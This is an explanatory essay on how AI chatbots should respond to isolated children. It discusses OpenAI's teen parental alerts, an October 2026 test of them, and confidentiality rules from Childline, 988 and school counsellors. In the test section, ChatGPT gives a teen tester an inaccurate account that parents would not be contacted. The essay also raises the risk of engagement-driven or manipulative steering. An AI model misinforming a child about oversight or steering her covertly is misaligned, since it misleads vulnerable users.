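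They then rehearse. The girl's first draft is a long explanation that begins with something one of the others said in September. The assistant asks which part she would want the librarian to know if she could say only one thing, and she cuts the draft to "Can I stay in here today? Something happened with my group." The assistant can also play a busy librarian who asks her to come back at break, so that an ordinary delay doesn't feel like a refusal. OpenAI restricts romantic, sexual and violent role-play with teens, but those limits don't rule out this kind of rehearsal. Some children struggle to find the words, like the 14-year-old who asked a chatbot how to say something kind to a friend. Helping them with the words may lead them to speak, but this is a guess.

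By now it is after midnight, and the assistant suggests that she stop and get some sleep. OpenAI's rule against quitting a conversation about mental health shouldn't prevent this, because she is safe, has a plan, and can write again tomorrow.

### The following days

The next afternoon she is back with a worksheet on fractions. The assistant asks once how the presentation went and whether she saw the librarian. She says that she gave her part alone and it was all right, and that she sat in the library but said nothing because other people were there.

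If nobody asks, she can easily let the plan lapse, and she may conclude that it was only a way of getting rid of her. The question has to make "no" easy to say, because a child who expects disappointment may stop mentioning the subject or make up a conversation. So the assistant treats the visit as a start and asks what would make it easier, and she decides to write a note.

The assistant can follow up like this only if it remembers the plan. It may lose the older parts of a very long conversation, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. A company that wants its assistant to follow up needs to store the plan where the model will have access to it, preferably as a short note that the girl can read and delete. The assistant should ask inside the chat and not through a phone notification, because a lock-screen message asking whether she has told the librarian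 yet would be dangerous in some families.

A week later she reports that she handed over the note and that the librarian talked with her for ten minutes. The librarian has offered to speak to her form tutor, and she isn't sure she wants that. The assistant can help her work out what worries her about it, then suggest that she tell the librarian. Now that the librarian knows too, the assistant should ask in later conversations what the librarian thinks before offering much of its own opinion, so that the girl takes new worries to the librarian first. Once she does, the assistant can mostly go back to helping her with fractions.

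If the librarian had been brisk and told her to ignore the other girls, the assistant would have needed to say that this was a disappointing answer, and that one busy adult's response doesn't show how the next will respond. They would then have looked for a second person. After several failed attempts, the assistant should suggest a helpline and stay with her while she opens the chat or makes the call. This supported handover is easier for her than being given a phone number at the bottom of a message.

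No published trial appears to have tested this sequence, or anything much like it, with isolated children. A company that adopts the sequence is adapting the habits of good counsellors and teachers to a machine that cannot see the child.

### A 9-year-old and a 17-year-old

OpenAI wrote the Under-18 Principles for teens, and most chatbots set a minimum age of 13. A 9-year-old who sends the girl's message is probably using a parent's account or has given a false age. If age prediction identifies her as under 18, she gets a version of ChatGPT meant for children at least four years older. Evans asks AI developers to take a more protective approach to younger users but doesn't specify what it should involve.

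With a 9-year-old, the assistant should ask one short question at a time, starting with whether somebody hurt or scared her. It should also try to bring in an adult the same night, because she can't easily email a teacher or arrange to see a librarian but can often walk down the corridor to a grown-up. Unless her answers suggest that someone at home is the problem, the assistant can ask which grown-up is in the house and give her a sentence to say to them, such as "I had a bad day and I can't sleep." It should tell her often, in plain words, that it is a computer program. It has little reason to keep discussing her feelings for weeks, since she depends on adults for almost everything and needs one of them to know what is wrong.

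A 17-year-old can do far more for himself than a younger child can. In many places he can see a doctor or counsellor alone, and he might well choose to confide in a friend his own age. The assistant can set out the options with their drawbacks and let him pick, and it needn't suggest his parents again if he has given a reason for leaving them out. It still asks him directly about his safety and tells him who might see the chat.

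When he turns 18, the teen rules stop applying, including the ban on romantic language, while the general rule against undermining his relationships remains. If he has confided in an assistant since he was 15, it could start talking to him differently within a day. The assistant should tell him some weeks ahead what will change. He may also be about to leave school and lose touch with the adults there, so those weeks are a good time to find somebody he can still reach afterwards.

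### Objections

Repeated referral can feel like rejection. A child who hears about counsellors every time she mentions her feelings will learn that the assistant is trying to pass her on, and she may stop mentioning them. Supporters reply that the fault lies in how assistants usually refer children, which is to add the same sentence to every answer and then stop talking. In the conversation above, the assistant listened and helped first, mentioned other people only once on the first night, then asked about a particular librarian, and kept talking whatever the girl answered. When a child is in danger, an assistant should repeat the referral even if she resents it. At other times it could probably mention other people less often, though an assistant that almost never does so is hard to tell from a friend, and no one has worked out how often is right.

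When a child can't name anyone, the assistant can end up repeating itself. It suggests an adult, and she says there isn't one. It suggests the school counsellor, but her school doesn't have one, so it suggests an adult again. It can partly solve this by asking about someone who has been fair to her once, such as a neighbour, a coach or last year's teacher, rather than someone she trusts. A helpline would also put her in touch with a person, and OpenAI works with ThroughLine to show users helplines for their location. For some children all of this will fail. The assistant should then say openly that it can't find anyone for now either and that this isn't her fault, instead of starting the list again. It can keep helping with each day's problems and help her look for places where she might meet people, such as a club or a Saturday class. But it can't supply an adult where there is none, and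 a helpline counsellor won't sit with her at lunch. The problem lies in the services and people around her, and the assistant wouldn't fix it by withdrawing.

Another objection is that the assistant should not steer her at all. OpenAI forbids its models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and working towards human contact for a girl who asked only for company could look like such an agenda. Guidance differs from manipulation mostly in being open. The assistant can tell her it thinks she would be better off with a person who knows about her situation, and let her disagree, as a decent teacher would. Making its replies duller each week so that she drifts away would be manipulation, even for a good end.

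A harder objection from supporters of withdrawal is that good listening may itself keep the child confiding in the assistant instead of in people. Forbidding the assistant to claim feelings removes some of the attraction, but it is still patient, available at midnight and able to remember the librarian's part in the story. There is still little evidence on whether confiding in an assistant deepens isolation. A company that earns more when people use its product also has a financial reason to interpret "keep talking" broadly.

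As safeguards, the assistant can end conversations at a natural point and avoid inviting the girl back. OpenAI already shows teens reminders to take breaks. The assistant can also judge its success by how many people know what she has told it, rather than by how much better she says she feels after each chat. If she has written every evening for three months and nobody else knows, the method has failed for her, however kind the conversations were. The assistant should gently tell her so and propose something different, such as contacting a helpline together that week. Supporters who would let the same conversations run for another three months have accepted the friend-like role they set out to avoid.

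## The view that parents should be told when a child is in danger

Whether an assistant steps back or keeps talking, it is still up to the child to tell an adult. Supporters of parental alerts think this asks too much of a child whose life may be at risk. They want the company to alert a parent when the child's chats suggest serious danger.

People who hold this view argue that a parent has a duty to keep the child safe and usually has the legal power to get her treatment. A parent can also sit with her at night, take her to a doctor in the morning and stay with her for the rest of the week. But parents can't act on a danger they don't know about, and the families of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine say they were in that position.

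Supporters also argue that staying silent can do more harm than a false alarm. A girl may be furious for months if her mother gets a needless alert, but she could die if nobody hears about a real danger. They therefore put protecting her life above keeping her secret. The argument is strongest when the danger is grave and the parent is kind. It is weaker if an alert might reach a violent father, or if knowing that one could be sent stops her from writing about what matters.

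This view also calls for telling parents only when a child is in danger. The girl's message at 11:40 gave no sign of danger, so her mother would not be told about it. A company could instead alert parents whenever a child says she has nobody to talk to, but many of those alerts would be about children who are only lonely. For most isolated children, parental alerts can therefore only back up what the assistant does in conversation.

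### OpenAI's order of priorities

OpenAI adopted this view three weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued it. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that the company puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teens. If a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents. If it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities.

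He gave privacy much more weight for adults. He wanted their conversations with an AI to have the same kind of legal protection as conversations with a doctor or lawyer, with exceptions for the gravest risks, such as a threat to someone's life.

### How an alert reaches a parent

If the girl writes some weeks later that she has been thinking about killing herself, several things have to happen before OpenAI tells her mother.

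ChatGPT first has to treat the girl as a teen, which it does from the start if she gave her real age at sign-up. If she claimed to be an adult, OpenAI relies on age prediction. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as the age of the account, the times of day she is active, her patterns of use and the age she stated. A later help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics she talks about. These signals can mislead, since a maths tutor who asks about fractions every weekday at five might look like a schoolchild. OpenAI says the system defaults to the safer version when it is unsure. An adult whom it misjudges can correct the error by sending a selfie or an identity document to an outside firm, Persona.

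OpenAI may know that a girl is a teen but not who her mother is, so the two accounts have to be linked. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that either of them can send an invitation by text or email, which the other must accept. A teen can link to only one parent or guardian at a time. Alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked, but they may take a few hours to start working. Either person can end the link at any time. If the girl ends it, her mother gets a notice and the alerts stop.

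Requiring the girl's consent leaves out families where she says no. But it also makes it harder for a stranger, or a relative she has moved away from, to link himself to her account by claiming to be her parent.

Once the accounts are linked, software scans her messages for signs that she may be thinking about harming herself. When the alerts launched, OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) described a small team of specially trained people who review each flagged case before a parent is alerted. If they see signs of acute distress, the company contacts her mother by email, text message and phone notification. OpenAI expected some false alarms and thought it better to alert a parent than to stay silent.

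The message briefly describes the concern and may list places to get help. It includes none of the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff won't provide a transcript. This keeps everything else the girl has written private, perhaps about a crush or her mother, but it also means her mother has to start a very hard conversation knowing almost nothing. OpenAI advises parents to ask about immediate safety, listen without judgement, and help the teen contact someone they trust, a professional or a helpline.

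The last step, calling the authorities, is the least clear. Altman wrote that OpenAI "will" do so if it can't reach a parent and harm is imminent. On the same day, OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) said the company "may" involve law enforcement, and at the launch two weeks later OpenAI was still working out the process. The current help page tells parents to contact emergency services themselves and doesn't mention OpenAI doing so. Altman's promise also covered every under-18 user with suicidal thoughts, whereas the alerts cover only those with a linked account, so if the girl has never linked hers, OpenAI has no parent to contact first.

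OpenAI widened the alerts twice in 2026. Since July it has told parents when it bans a linked teen's account for violent activity. A note added to the Swedish version of the launch page, OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), says these alerts are not meant for fiction, gaming, discussion of news or politics, general anger or abstract questions. OpenAI is now also introducing notices for when ChatGPT ends a conversation or suspends an account over possible violence. A teen with no other confidant would lose the assistant just as his parents learned that something was wrong, so they would also need to know that he had lost his only confidant.

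The second extension covers eating disorders. OpenAI announced it on 18 August with ChatGPT for Teens, and it went live on 10 September, according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute. Human reviewers check these cases too before a message goes out.

OpenAI's list of triggers does not include abuse, grooming or bullying. Leaving out abuse makes sense because the linked parent may be the abuser. But the safety of a girl who discloses abuse then depends on what the assistant tells her and whether she acts on it.

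Meta's teen accounts on Instagram, which Fortune (2026) compares with OpenAI's teen version, have tighter limits on content, chat and privacy than regular accounts. These limits control what a teen can see and do, but by themselves they don't alert a parent when she is in danger. Character.AI no longer offers open-ended chat to under-18s, so it should have few conversations that call for an alert, except with children who pass as adults. Some specialised products alert parents faster than ChatGPT does. When the institute tested AI mental health apps designed for teens, an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes.

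### The October 2026 test

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on 7 October 2026, rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for anyone under 18. The institute asked OpenAI to keep teens off ChatGPT until independent tests showed that the safeguards worked. It discloses in the assessment that it takes money from industry, including from makers of some products it evaluates, and says it has full editorial independence.

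Its staff had already been testing ChatGPT when OpenAI announced the teen version, which gave them a baseline. They ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half between 13 July and 17 August and the rest between 25 August and 28 September. Most accounts had a stated age of 13 to 17. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so any difference in the results may not be due to the teen settings.

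To find out what triggers an alert, the testers created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each one to a parent account. They posed as four invented teens. A 14-year-old with an abusive father was thinking about suicide, a 13-year-old was harming herself, and a 16-year-old and a 17-year-old had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. The testers disclosed the danger explicitly in all of them, but none triggered an alert.

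The 14-year-old character also wrote that her father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. An alert to the linked parent might have been the worst outcome for her, so the lack of alerts on those accounts is not clearly a failure. It would be a failure if the system had missed the danger, which seems more likely given that it sent no alerts for the other three characters either.

The rest of the testing ran for weeks and produced four alerts. Before the launch, the testers sent 990 prompts from the account of a supposed 13-year-old. Child psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of them warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline. The prompts triggered two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, the testers sent 450 prompts from a different account, and 251 of them warranted a crisis resource. These prompts triggered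 one alert about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating, each within an hour of testing on that topic. Neither of these alerts gave the time of the conversation, and neither was repeated when the conversations continued.

The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on weeks of accumulated history rather than on how serious a single conversation is. Four alerts are weak evidence for that. The testers received one of them on 28 August, three days after the second round began, which doesn't fit well with weeks of history unless the account was already in use. Human reviewers may also have doubted a new account that contained only a crisis. If the institute is right, the consequences are serious for a child like the girl, whose months of history are nearly all about fractions. The institute warns that a teen with a history like hers who discloses a crisis for the first time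 may be no better protected than one on a new account.

ChatGPT also misinformed a tester about the alerts. On a linked account registered to a 16-year-old, with alerts on, it said it would not contact parents. Even if the model itself doesn't contact them, the company may, and a teen would reasonably take the answer to mean that her parents would not find out.

The testers then looked at what ChatGPT told the child to do. Psychiatrists had marked 201 of 390 different prompts about mental health as warranting a crisis resource. The testers ran these on linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds, before and after the launch.

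| What the reply contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals that the psychiatrists thought necessary. A reply that only urged the child to tell a trusted adult counted as a miss. That reply might be the best one for a girl with a kind mother at home, but a child who has said there is no such adult needs a hotline. The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on prompts about depression. On prompts about suicide and self-harm it fell from 88% to 77%, although 88% of those replies still pointed to some kind of help.

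ChatGPT also asked fewer questions. Before the launch, nearly all its replies to these 201 prompts contained at least one, often asking whether the child was safe at that moment. Afterwards only 13% did. With fewer answers from the child, the software that scans for danger also has less information. The clinicians still found much of the content sound, and in some areas better than before. ChatGPT refused to help one supposed teen hide a sign of an eating disorder from her mother, and repeatedly urged her to tell her mother and see a paediatrician.

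For the age test, the institute registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, the testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, about puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing a lift from their parents. Eventually they wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but the accounts never moved to the teen version. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026), who writes as part of the testing team, calls seven days a long time for a child to go without the teen protections. A parent who saw ChatGPT address her daughter as a 13-year-old could easily assume that the protections were on.

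### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI disputed the findings on alerts, age and referrals. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), the company's main objection to the alert test was that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking. OpenAI told the institute that linking takes about three hours, then added this to a help page. The testers found that some of their accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. None had produced an alert, so the testers stood by their conclusion.

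OpenAI's point rules out some accounts as evidence, but the institute doesn't say how many were past the three hours, so it is unclear how much evidence remains. If there were only five and the system caught 90% of such conversations, the chance of no alert from any of them would be one in 100,000. Even a system that caught 45% would have only about a one in twenty chance of sending none. These figures assume that the five runs were independent, which they may not be if reviewers distrust new accounts in general. Still, a handful of accounts past the three hours would be enough to show that the alerts are not reliable for a first disclosure on a new account.

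The delay also matters to families because parents may well link an account on the evening they start to worry. If the girl's mother had done so at nine, the alerts might not have been working by 11:40.

OpenAI said that its system for judging age is designed to wait for several signals and can take up to two weeks. In the meantime, it said, users whose age is uncertain get some extra content protections, weaker than those for teens. The institute stopped after one week, so it showed only that the switch to teen protections can fail to happen in that time. A single "I'm 13" may be a joke or a line of fiction, but these testers had also given other signs of their age throughout the week.

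OpenAI said its larger-scale data showed an increase in the hotline resources displayed to under-18s over the same period. Both findings could be true, because the institute measured how often replies to a fixed set of prompts included a referral, while the number of displays can rise because more teens are using ChatGPT or writing about different things. If OpenAI published the share of crisis conversations in which a teen saw a hotline, outsiders could compare it with the institute's figure.

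Common Sense Media was more hopeful a year earlier, when parental controls launched. Robbie Torney called them "a good starting point" and said they worked best alongside conversations at home. After the October test, he told Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that parents would take OpenAI's announcement to mean "this chatbot will tell you if your kid is in trouble". A parent who believes that may ask their child fewer questions. An unreliable alert could then leave a child worse off than no alert, though nobody seems to have measured whether parents do ask fewer questions.

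### An illustration of false alarms

Even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when the danger is rare. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose that 1,000,000 teens use an assistant and that 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are in serious danger. The software correctly flags 90% of these teens, or 1,350, and misses 150. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500, or 9,985. Only about 12% of the 11,335 flags are correct. A false flag might come from an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* or from a girl asking how to help a friend.

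If the company passed every flag to a parent, about seven in eight of the alerts would be wrong. Human review is meant to prevent this. If reviewers rejected 95% of the false flags and 5% of the correct ones, about 1,283 correct alerts and 499 false ones would remain, so 72% would be correct. Parents can probably accept that rate if the message says "may" and they have learned what it means.

However, the review takes a lot of work. At ten minutes a case, 11,335 cases need about 1,890 hours. If the flags all arrived in one week, reviewing them would take 47 full-time staff per million teens. The staff would also have to cover nights and weekends, because the institute says OpenAI aims to notify a parent within an hour.

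A company can reduce the reviewers' workload by making the software require stronger evidence before it flags an account. Suppose it now wrongly flags only 0.1% of the teens who are not in danger but catches only 60% of those who are. The reviewers then get about 1,000 false flags and 900 correct ones, which is a manageable week's work, but the software misses 600 children instead of 150. One way to do this is to wait for repeated signs of danger, which would produce much the same pattern as the institute reported. Whether OpenAI does this is not public.

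The harm from a false alarm also varies between families. One mother will have an awkward talk with her daughter and be relieved. Another will search her daughter's phone and take it away, and the girl will lose both her privacy and the assistant because of an essay. OpenAI's view that it is better to alert a parent than to stay silent is easy to accept for the first family, but for the second, the case for alerting depends on how many real dangers the company catches for each false alarm.

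### An illustration of coverage

An alert helps only if every step before it works. Take a teen who is in serious danger, and suppose there is a 70% chance that the company knows she is under 18. If it does, there is a 10% chance that she has a linked parent. If she has one, there is a 90% chance that the software and the reviewers catch the danger, and once the alert arrives, an 80% chance that the parent acts well. These numbers are invented too. Multiplying them gives

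0.7 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.0504,

or about 5%. Of the 1,500 teens in danger in the previous example, alerts would help about 76. That would be well worth having, but the other 1,424 would depend on something else.

By this calculation, getting more families to link their accounts would help teens as a whole more than improving detection would. Perfect detection would raise the result only from 5% to 5.6%. If half the teens whose age the company knew had a linked parent, instead of a tenth, it would rise to about 25%. Most of the argument between OpenAI and the institute concerns detection, which matters a great deal to families who have linked their accounts and rely on the alerts.

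That number does not seem to be public. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed it in August as unknown to outsiders, along with how long alerts take and how often the system fails to send one. The 10% here could be far too high or too low.

### Whether isolated children have a linked parent

An average over all teens may also be misleading for a child whose only confidant is an assistant. There seem to be no published data on whether such children are less likely to have a linked parent, but there are reasons to expect it. Linking requires a parent who knows about the feature and a teen who agrees to it. A parent who is ill, away or dismissive of the child's worries is less likely to send the invitation. A child who confides in the assistant because she can't confide in her parents has an obvious reason to decline the invitation,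 or to remove the link later.

Some isolated children will be easier to reach, and parental alerts suit them best. A mother who has noticed that her daughter eats lunch alone and is always on her phone may be more eager than most parents to link the accounts. The girl in the example might accept an invitation without much thought if her parents are willing to help.

Alerts look unlikely to help the others. Suppose that only 5% of the isolated children whose age the company knows have a linked parent, that only 60% of those parents act well, and that the other numbers stay the same. Alerts would then help about 2% of the isolated children in danger. OpenAI could replace the 5% guess with a real figure by comparing how many teens have a linked parent among those who write that they have nobody to talk to and among the rest.

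The institute proposes either requiring teens to have a linked parent to use ChatGPT or finding some way to help those who don't have one. The requirement would greatly increase coverage among willing families. But unless she lied about her age, a child whose parents refuse, or who is afraid to ask them, would lose the assistant, just as she would if it withdrew. A milder version would invite a parent during sign-up but let the teen continue without one. This would avoid excluding any teens, though it would reach fewer families.

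OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature lets adults, but not teens, name one person whom the company may notify of a serious concern about suicide. A version for teens would let the girl name an aunt, or the librarian who lets her sit inside at lunch. The company would have to check that the person was a suitable adult and had agreed, since someone grooming a child could persuade her to name him. An aunt or a librarian also has less power than a parent to arrange treatment. Still, a girl who would never link her account to her father's might agree to name someone else.

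## The view that it should keep confidences as helplines and school counsellors do

A child without a linked account has no parent to alert, and a child with one may be afraid of the parent who would get the alert. Some people would therefore model the assistant on existing services for children with nobody to tell, such as helplines and school counsellors. Most of these promise limited confidentiality, meaning they keep what a child says private, apart from exceptions they explain in advance. Supporters of this view want the assistant to make a similar promise and the company to honour it.

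Supporters of this view argue that these services have decades of practice with children like the girl, while chatbot companies have had a few years. A child who knows the exceptions to confidentiality can decide when to mention something that would lead an adult to act. She can also tell one person a secret before anything else in her life changes. The drawback is that a counsellor sometimes knows someone is hurting a child and tells nobody for the time being, because the child hasn't agreed to it.

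### Childline's promise

Childline has run its free helpline since 1986. Childline's *Our confidentiality promise* gives six situations in which its counsellors may need to say or do something:

- the child asks them to;
- they believe that the child's life or someone else's is in danger;
- someone in a position of trust who could hurt other children, such as a teacher, sports coach or doctor, is hurting the child;
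- the child says that she is seriously hurting another person;
- the child tells them that someone is hurting another child, who can't tell anyone or doesn't understand what is happening;
- the law requires it, for example in a court case.

These rules keep more private than many adults would expect. In an answer to a child who worried about adding to the family's stress, Childline explains that even abuse or suicidal feelings can stay confidential unless counsellors think the child is going to die or another exception applies. If the girl said that her father hits her and that she didn't want anyone to know yet, a counsellor could agree to that. If her swimming coach hit her, the counsellor might have to tell someone, because the coach could be hurting other children too. Childline also gives the example of a father who threw a three-year-old across the room. A child that young can't ring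 for help, so a counsellor might have to tell someone even if an older sister wanted it kept secret.

The exception for danger to life covers danger "now or in the future", so a counsellor doesn't have to wait until a child is about to act. Counsellors try to talk to the child before they tell anyone, and discuss who would be the best person to tell and what might happen next. If they couldn't do this beforehand, they send a message to the child's Childline account, straight away or the next day, explaining what they did. They also contact whoever they told to find out what that person has done. A company that passes on information about a child could copy these practices without new technology.

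Childline may contact services such as the ambulance service, the police and social services, but not parents. When a child asked whether the helpline calls the police, Childline ended its reply with "We won't ever tell your parents or carer what you've said to us." OpenAI does nearly the opposite and sends its alerts only to a parent. Childline's choice protects a girl whose father is the danger, but it also means that a kind mother may learn nothing from the counsellor, even when she could help more than anyone else.

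A 13-year-old could easily miss that that sentence covers only what she said to the counsellor. If an ambulance comes to her house, her parents will find out that something is wrong. If she wants them to know, a counsellor can help her tell a family member or do it for her.

### The 988 Lifeline's order of steps

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is the American national crisis line, a network of more than 200 local centres that take calls, texts and online chats from people of all ages. Its counsellors try to keep the person in charge for as long as possible, even when her life is in danger. The Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) sets the order in which they act.

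Counsellors must ask about suicide in every conversation, including one that starts with a quarrel at school. The question in the policy is "Have you had any thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today?" If the person says yes, the counsellor carries out a safety assessment. The counsellor also asks whether they have done anything to harm themselves that day and, if they say yes, finds out at once whether an attempt is in progress.

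If the counsellor concludes that someone is at imminent risk, the counsellor first tries to get her to take part in keeping herself safe, then looks for the least invasive action that would work, such as a relative driving her to hospital. Sending emergency services without her consent is a last resort, but the counsellor must do it if those efforts have failed and she still can't or won't act to stay safe, or if an attempt has already begun. The centre must then confirm that the help reached her.

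Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, gives an idea of how often this happens. He works for Vibrant Emotional Health, the non-profit that runs the network. In the year to September 2021, 38 centres answered 336,894 calls and recorded the following:

| What the centres recorded | Calls | Share of all calls |
|---|---|---|
| Caller at imminent risk of suicide | 10,665 | 3.2% |
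| Emergency rescue with the caller's agreement | 2,705 | 0.8% |
| Emergency rescue without it | 2,258 | 0.7% |
| Rescue sent, but nobody could find the caller | 607 | 0.2% |

Counsellors sent help without the caller's agreement on about one call in 150. Most callers talked about suicide, or about something else, without anyone being sent to them. Supporters cite this as proof that a service can take danger seriously and still keep nearly everything private.

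The figures may not hold for children, because they cover callers of every age and predate the line's adoption of the 988 number in July 2022. The centres reported their own numbers, and some skipped months. They also counted rescues separately from callers at imminent risk, so dividing 2,258 by 10,665 doesn't reliably give the share of those callers who got help they hadn't agreed to.

Practice has also varied widely between centres. In a 2007 sample, before the network had a policy on imminent risk, one centre sent emergency services on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%. Drapeau also describes an earlier study in which researchers listened in on calls during 2003 and 2004. A suicide attempt was in progress on 33 of those calls, and counsellors sent emergency services on only six. On ten, they took no steps towards a rescue. The network wrote its guidelines partly because of that result.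 A policy of "least invasive first" needs a firm rule about when to stop negotiating, because a service that values gentleness above everything can fail to act when it must.

Even with such a rule, deciding whether a risk is imminent takes judgement. Drapeau notes that two counsellors may assess the same person differently, and that suicidal feelings can change within minutes. Some people would also set a different threshold, and Trans Lifeline, an American peer-support line, rejects rescue without consent altogether.

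### Asking directly about suicide

The school studies that found no harm in asking about suicide include a trial published in 2005 by Madelyn Gould and colleagues, with more than 2,300 students at six high schools in New York State. They randomly assigned some classes to a survey that included questions about suicide, and the others to the same survey without them. Two days later, the students who had been asked about suicide were no more distressed and no more likely to report suicidal thoughts than the rest. The questions also did not appear to harm the students most at risk, such as those with symptoms of depression or a past suicide attempt.

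These students answered at school, though, in a study whose staff could arrange help for anyone who said yes. A 988 counsellor who hears a yes also moves on to the safety assessment and can reach a supervisor at any hour. A company that adds the question to its assistant has to do the harder work of preparing it for the answer. If the girl says yes at 11:50, the assistant has to know what to ask next and which service is open in her country.

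### School counsellors and the duty to report abuse

A school counsellor offers less privacy than Childline but can do more to help the next day. *The School Counselor and Confidentiality*, by the American School Counselor Association, the profession's main body in the United States, gives two grounds for breaking a confidence: to prevent "serious and foreseeable harm" to the student or others, and to comply with the law or the school district's policies. Counsellors should tell students about these exceptions.

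"Foreseeable" is a lower threshold than "imminent". A counsellor who hears that a girl has stopped eating can foresee serious harm, though it may be weeks away. The association's standards have also stated that the answer depends on the student's age and development, the setting, the parents' rights and the kind of harm. A counsellor might keep quiet about a 17-year-old's drinking at one party but ring the parents of an 11-year-old who had done the same.

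Parents have a stronger position with school counsellors than with a helpline. The American School Counselor Association says in its ethical standards that counsellors should honour a student's privacy as far as possible, but it lists parental rights among the interests that can limit that privacy. DeCino et al. (2026) cite earlier work on the difficulty this creates for counsellors, who have to keep a student's confidence while respecting the parents and dealing with subjects such as suicide and self-harm.

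American school counsellors have little discretion about abuse. Every state requires certain professionals to report suspected child abuse, and school staff are nearly always among them. They need only a reasonable suspicion, and they don't need the child's consent. They report to a child protection agency or the police, which then investigate. One American high school's *Confidentiality Statement* therefore lists physical, emotional and sexual abuse among its exceptions to confidentiality, and says that if staff have to reveal something, they will work with the student on how to handle it. In Britain, Childline tells children that teachers, police officers and social workers have to pass on some things that its own counsellors can keep private.

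Laws like these usually name professions, such as teacher or nurse, and a chatbot belongs to none of them. Some American states put the duty to report on every adult, which could include an employee who reads a flagged chat. Federal law also requires online services to report any sexual images of children or attempts to entice a child online that they know about. That rule would not normally cover a girl's written account of her father hitting her. So for most disclosures of abuse, the company has to decide for itself whether to act as a school would or as Childline does.

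The school's rule would be hard for the company to copy because a counsellor has probably met the girl and can talk to her form tutor. The company may have only an email address and a paragraph that could be true, a joke or part of a story for English. Childline's rule requires less action, but Childline can leave abuse unreported for a while because a trained person has judged that the child isn't about to die. A company that does nothing when nobody there has made that judgement simply lacks a procedure and isn't following Childline's rule.

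### Gillick competence

English law also has a test for how much say a child should have. In the early 1980s Victoria Gillick, a mother of several daughters, challenged government guidance that let doctors give contraceptive advice to girls under 16 without telling their parents. The House of Lords ruled against her in 1985, holding that a child under 16 can consent to a treatment if she has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what it involves. People call such a child "Gillick competent". From 16, the law presumes that she can consent.

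Professionals assess a child's competence separately for each decision. A girl may be competent to agree to talk to a school nurse about her moods but not to refuse treatment for a serious eating disorder. The professional has to find out what she understands about the particular choice, including what could go wrong. Even if a child is competent, a doctor can still share information to protect her from serious harm, and the courts have overridden refusals of life-saving treatment.

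The test's reasoning is useful to an assistant, even though the test doesn't strictly govern a chat about a horrible day, where nobody is proposing treatment. It is based on what the child understands, whereas a company would more naturally go by the child's age. A 13-year-old who doesn't want to tell her mother about a cruel group chat, and can explain that she would rather tell the librarian first, understands the choice well enough to make it. If she doesn't want to tell anyone that a man she met online has asked to meet her, she probably doesn't understand the danger, and her wish should count for less.

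A clinician forms such a view in person, with time to rephrase questions. The assistant has only what the child types, which may make her seem more or less mature than she is. It can reasonably use the idea to decide how hard to press her about telling an adult, but it shouldn't use it to declare her competent to keep a danger secret. A company also shouldn't treat a ticked "I understand" box as evidence that she understands.

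### How the rules treat the girl's message

None of the exceptions applies to what the girl wrote at 11:40. A Childline counsellor would talk with her for as long as she liked and tell nobody. A 988 counsellor would ask about suicide, then do much the same. Her school counsellor could also keep the trouble with the group chat private, though he would probably want her permission to speak to the science teacher. Their rules start to differ once she says more.

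| What she adds | Childline | 988 Lifeline | American school counsellor |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sometimes thinks about suicide but has no intention of acting | Can keep it private | Assesses her safety and plans with her | Would usually tell a parent |
| She is going to end her life tonight | Gets help, and tries to talk to her about it first | Seeks her agreement, and sends help without it as a last resort | Gets emergency help and tells a parent |
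| Her father hits her | Can keep it private unless a life is in danger | State law decides | Reports it to the authorities |
| Her swimming coach hits her | May tell someone, to protect other children | State law decides | Would usually have to report it |

The services agree on what to do when a child's life is in immediate danger, but disagree most about what to do when her father is hitting her. A school counsellor who reports him may get her out of danger within days. But if the agency visits, finds too little to act on and leaves, she has to live with a man who knows that she talked. Childline avoids this by letting her decide whether to report him, but accepts that he may go on hitting her while she decides. Its defence is that she might have told nobody if it did not keep her confidence, and the strength of that defence depends on how many children would have stayed silent.

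An assistant modelled on these services would handle the first night almost exactly as supporters of keeping the conversation going recommend. It would also have a fixed rule about what stays private, and would tell the girl before anyone contacts someone else about her, unless warning her would put her in more danger.

### How far an assistant resembles a helpline

A counsellor who can't tell whether a 13-year-old means what she says can consult a supervisor while the child is still on the line. The 988 network also has a supervisor review every request for an emergency rescue, ideally within 72 hours and with the counsellor present. An AI assistant usually has nobody to consult. OpenAI's reviewers judge whether to alert a parent, but they don't help the assistant with its next reply. A company could employ counsellors to join these conversations, though it would need a great many of them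 at night.

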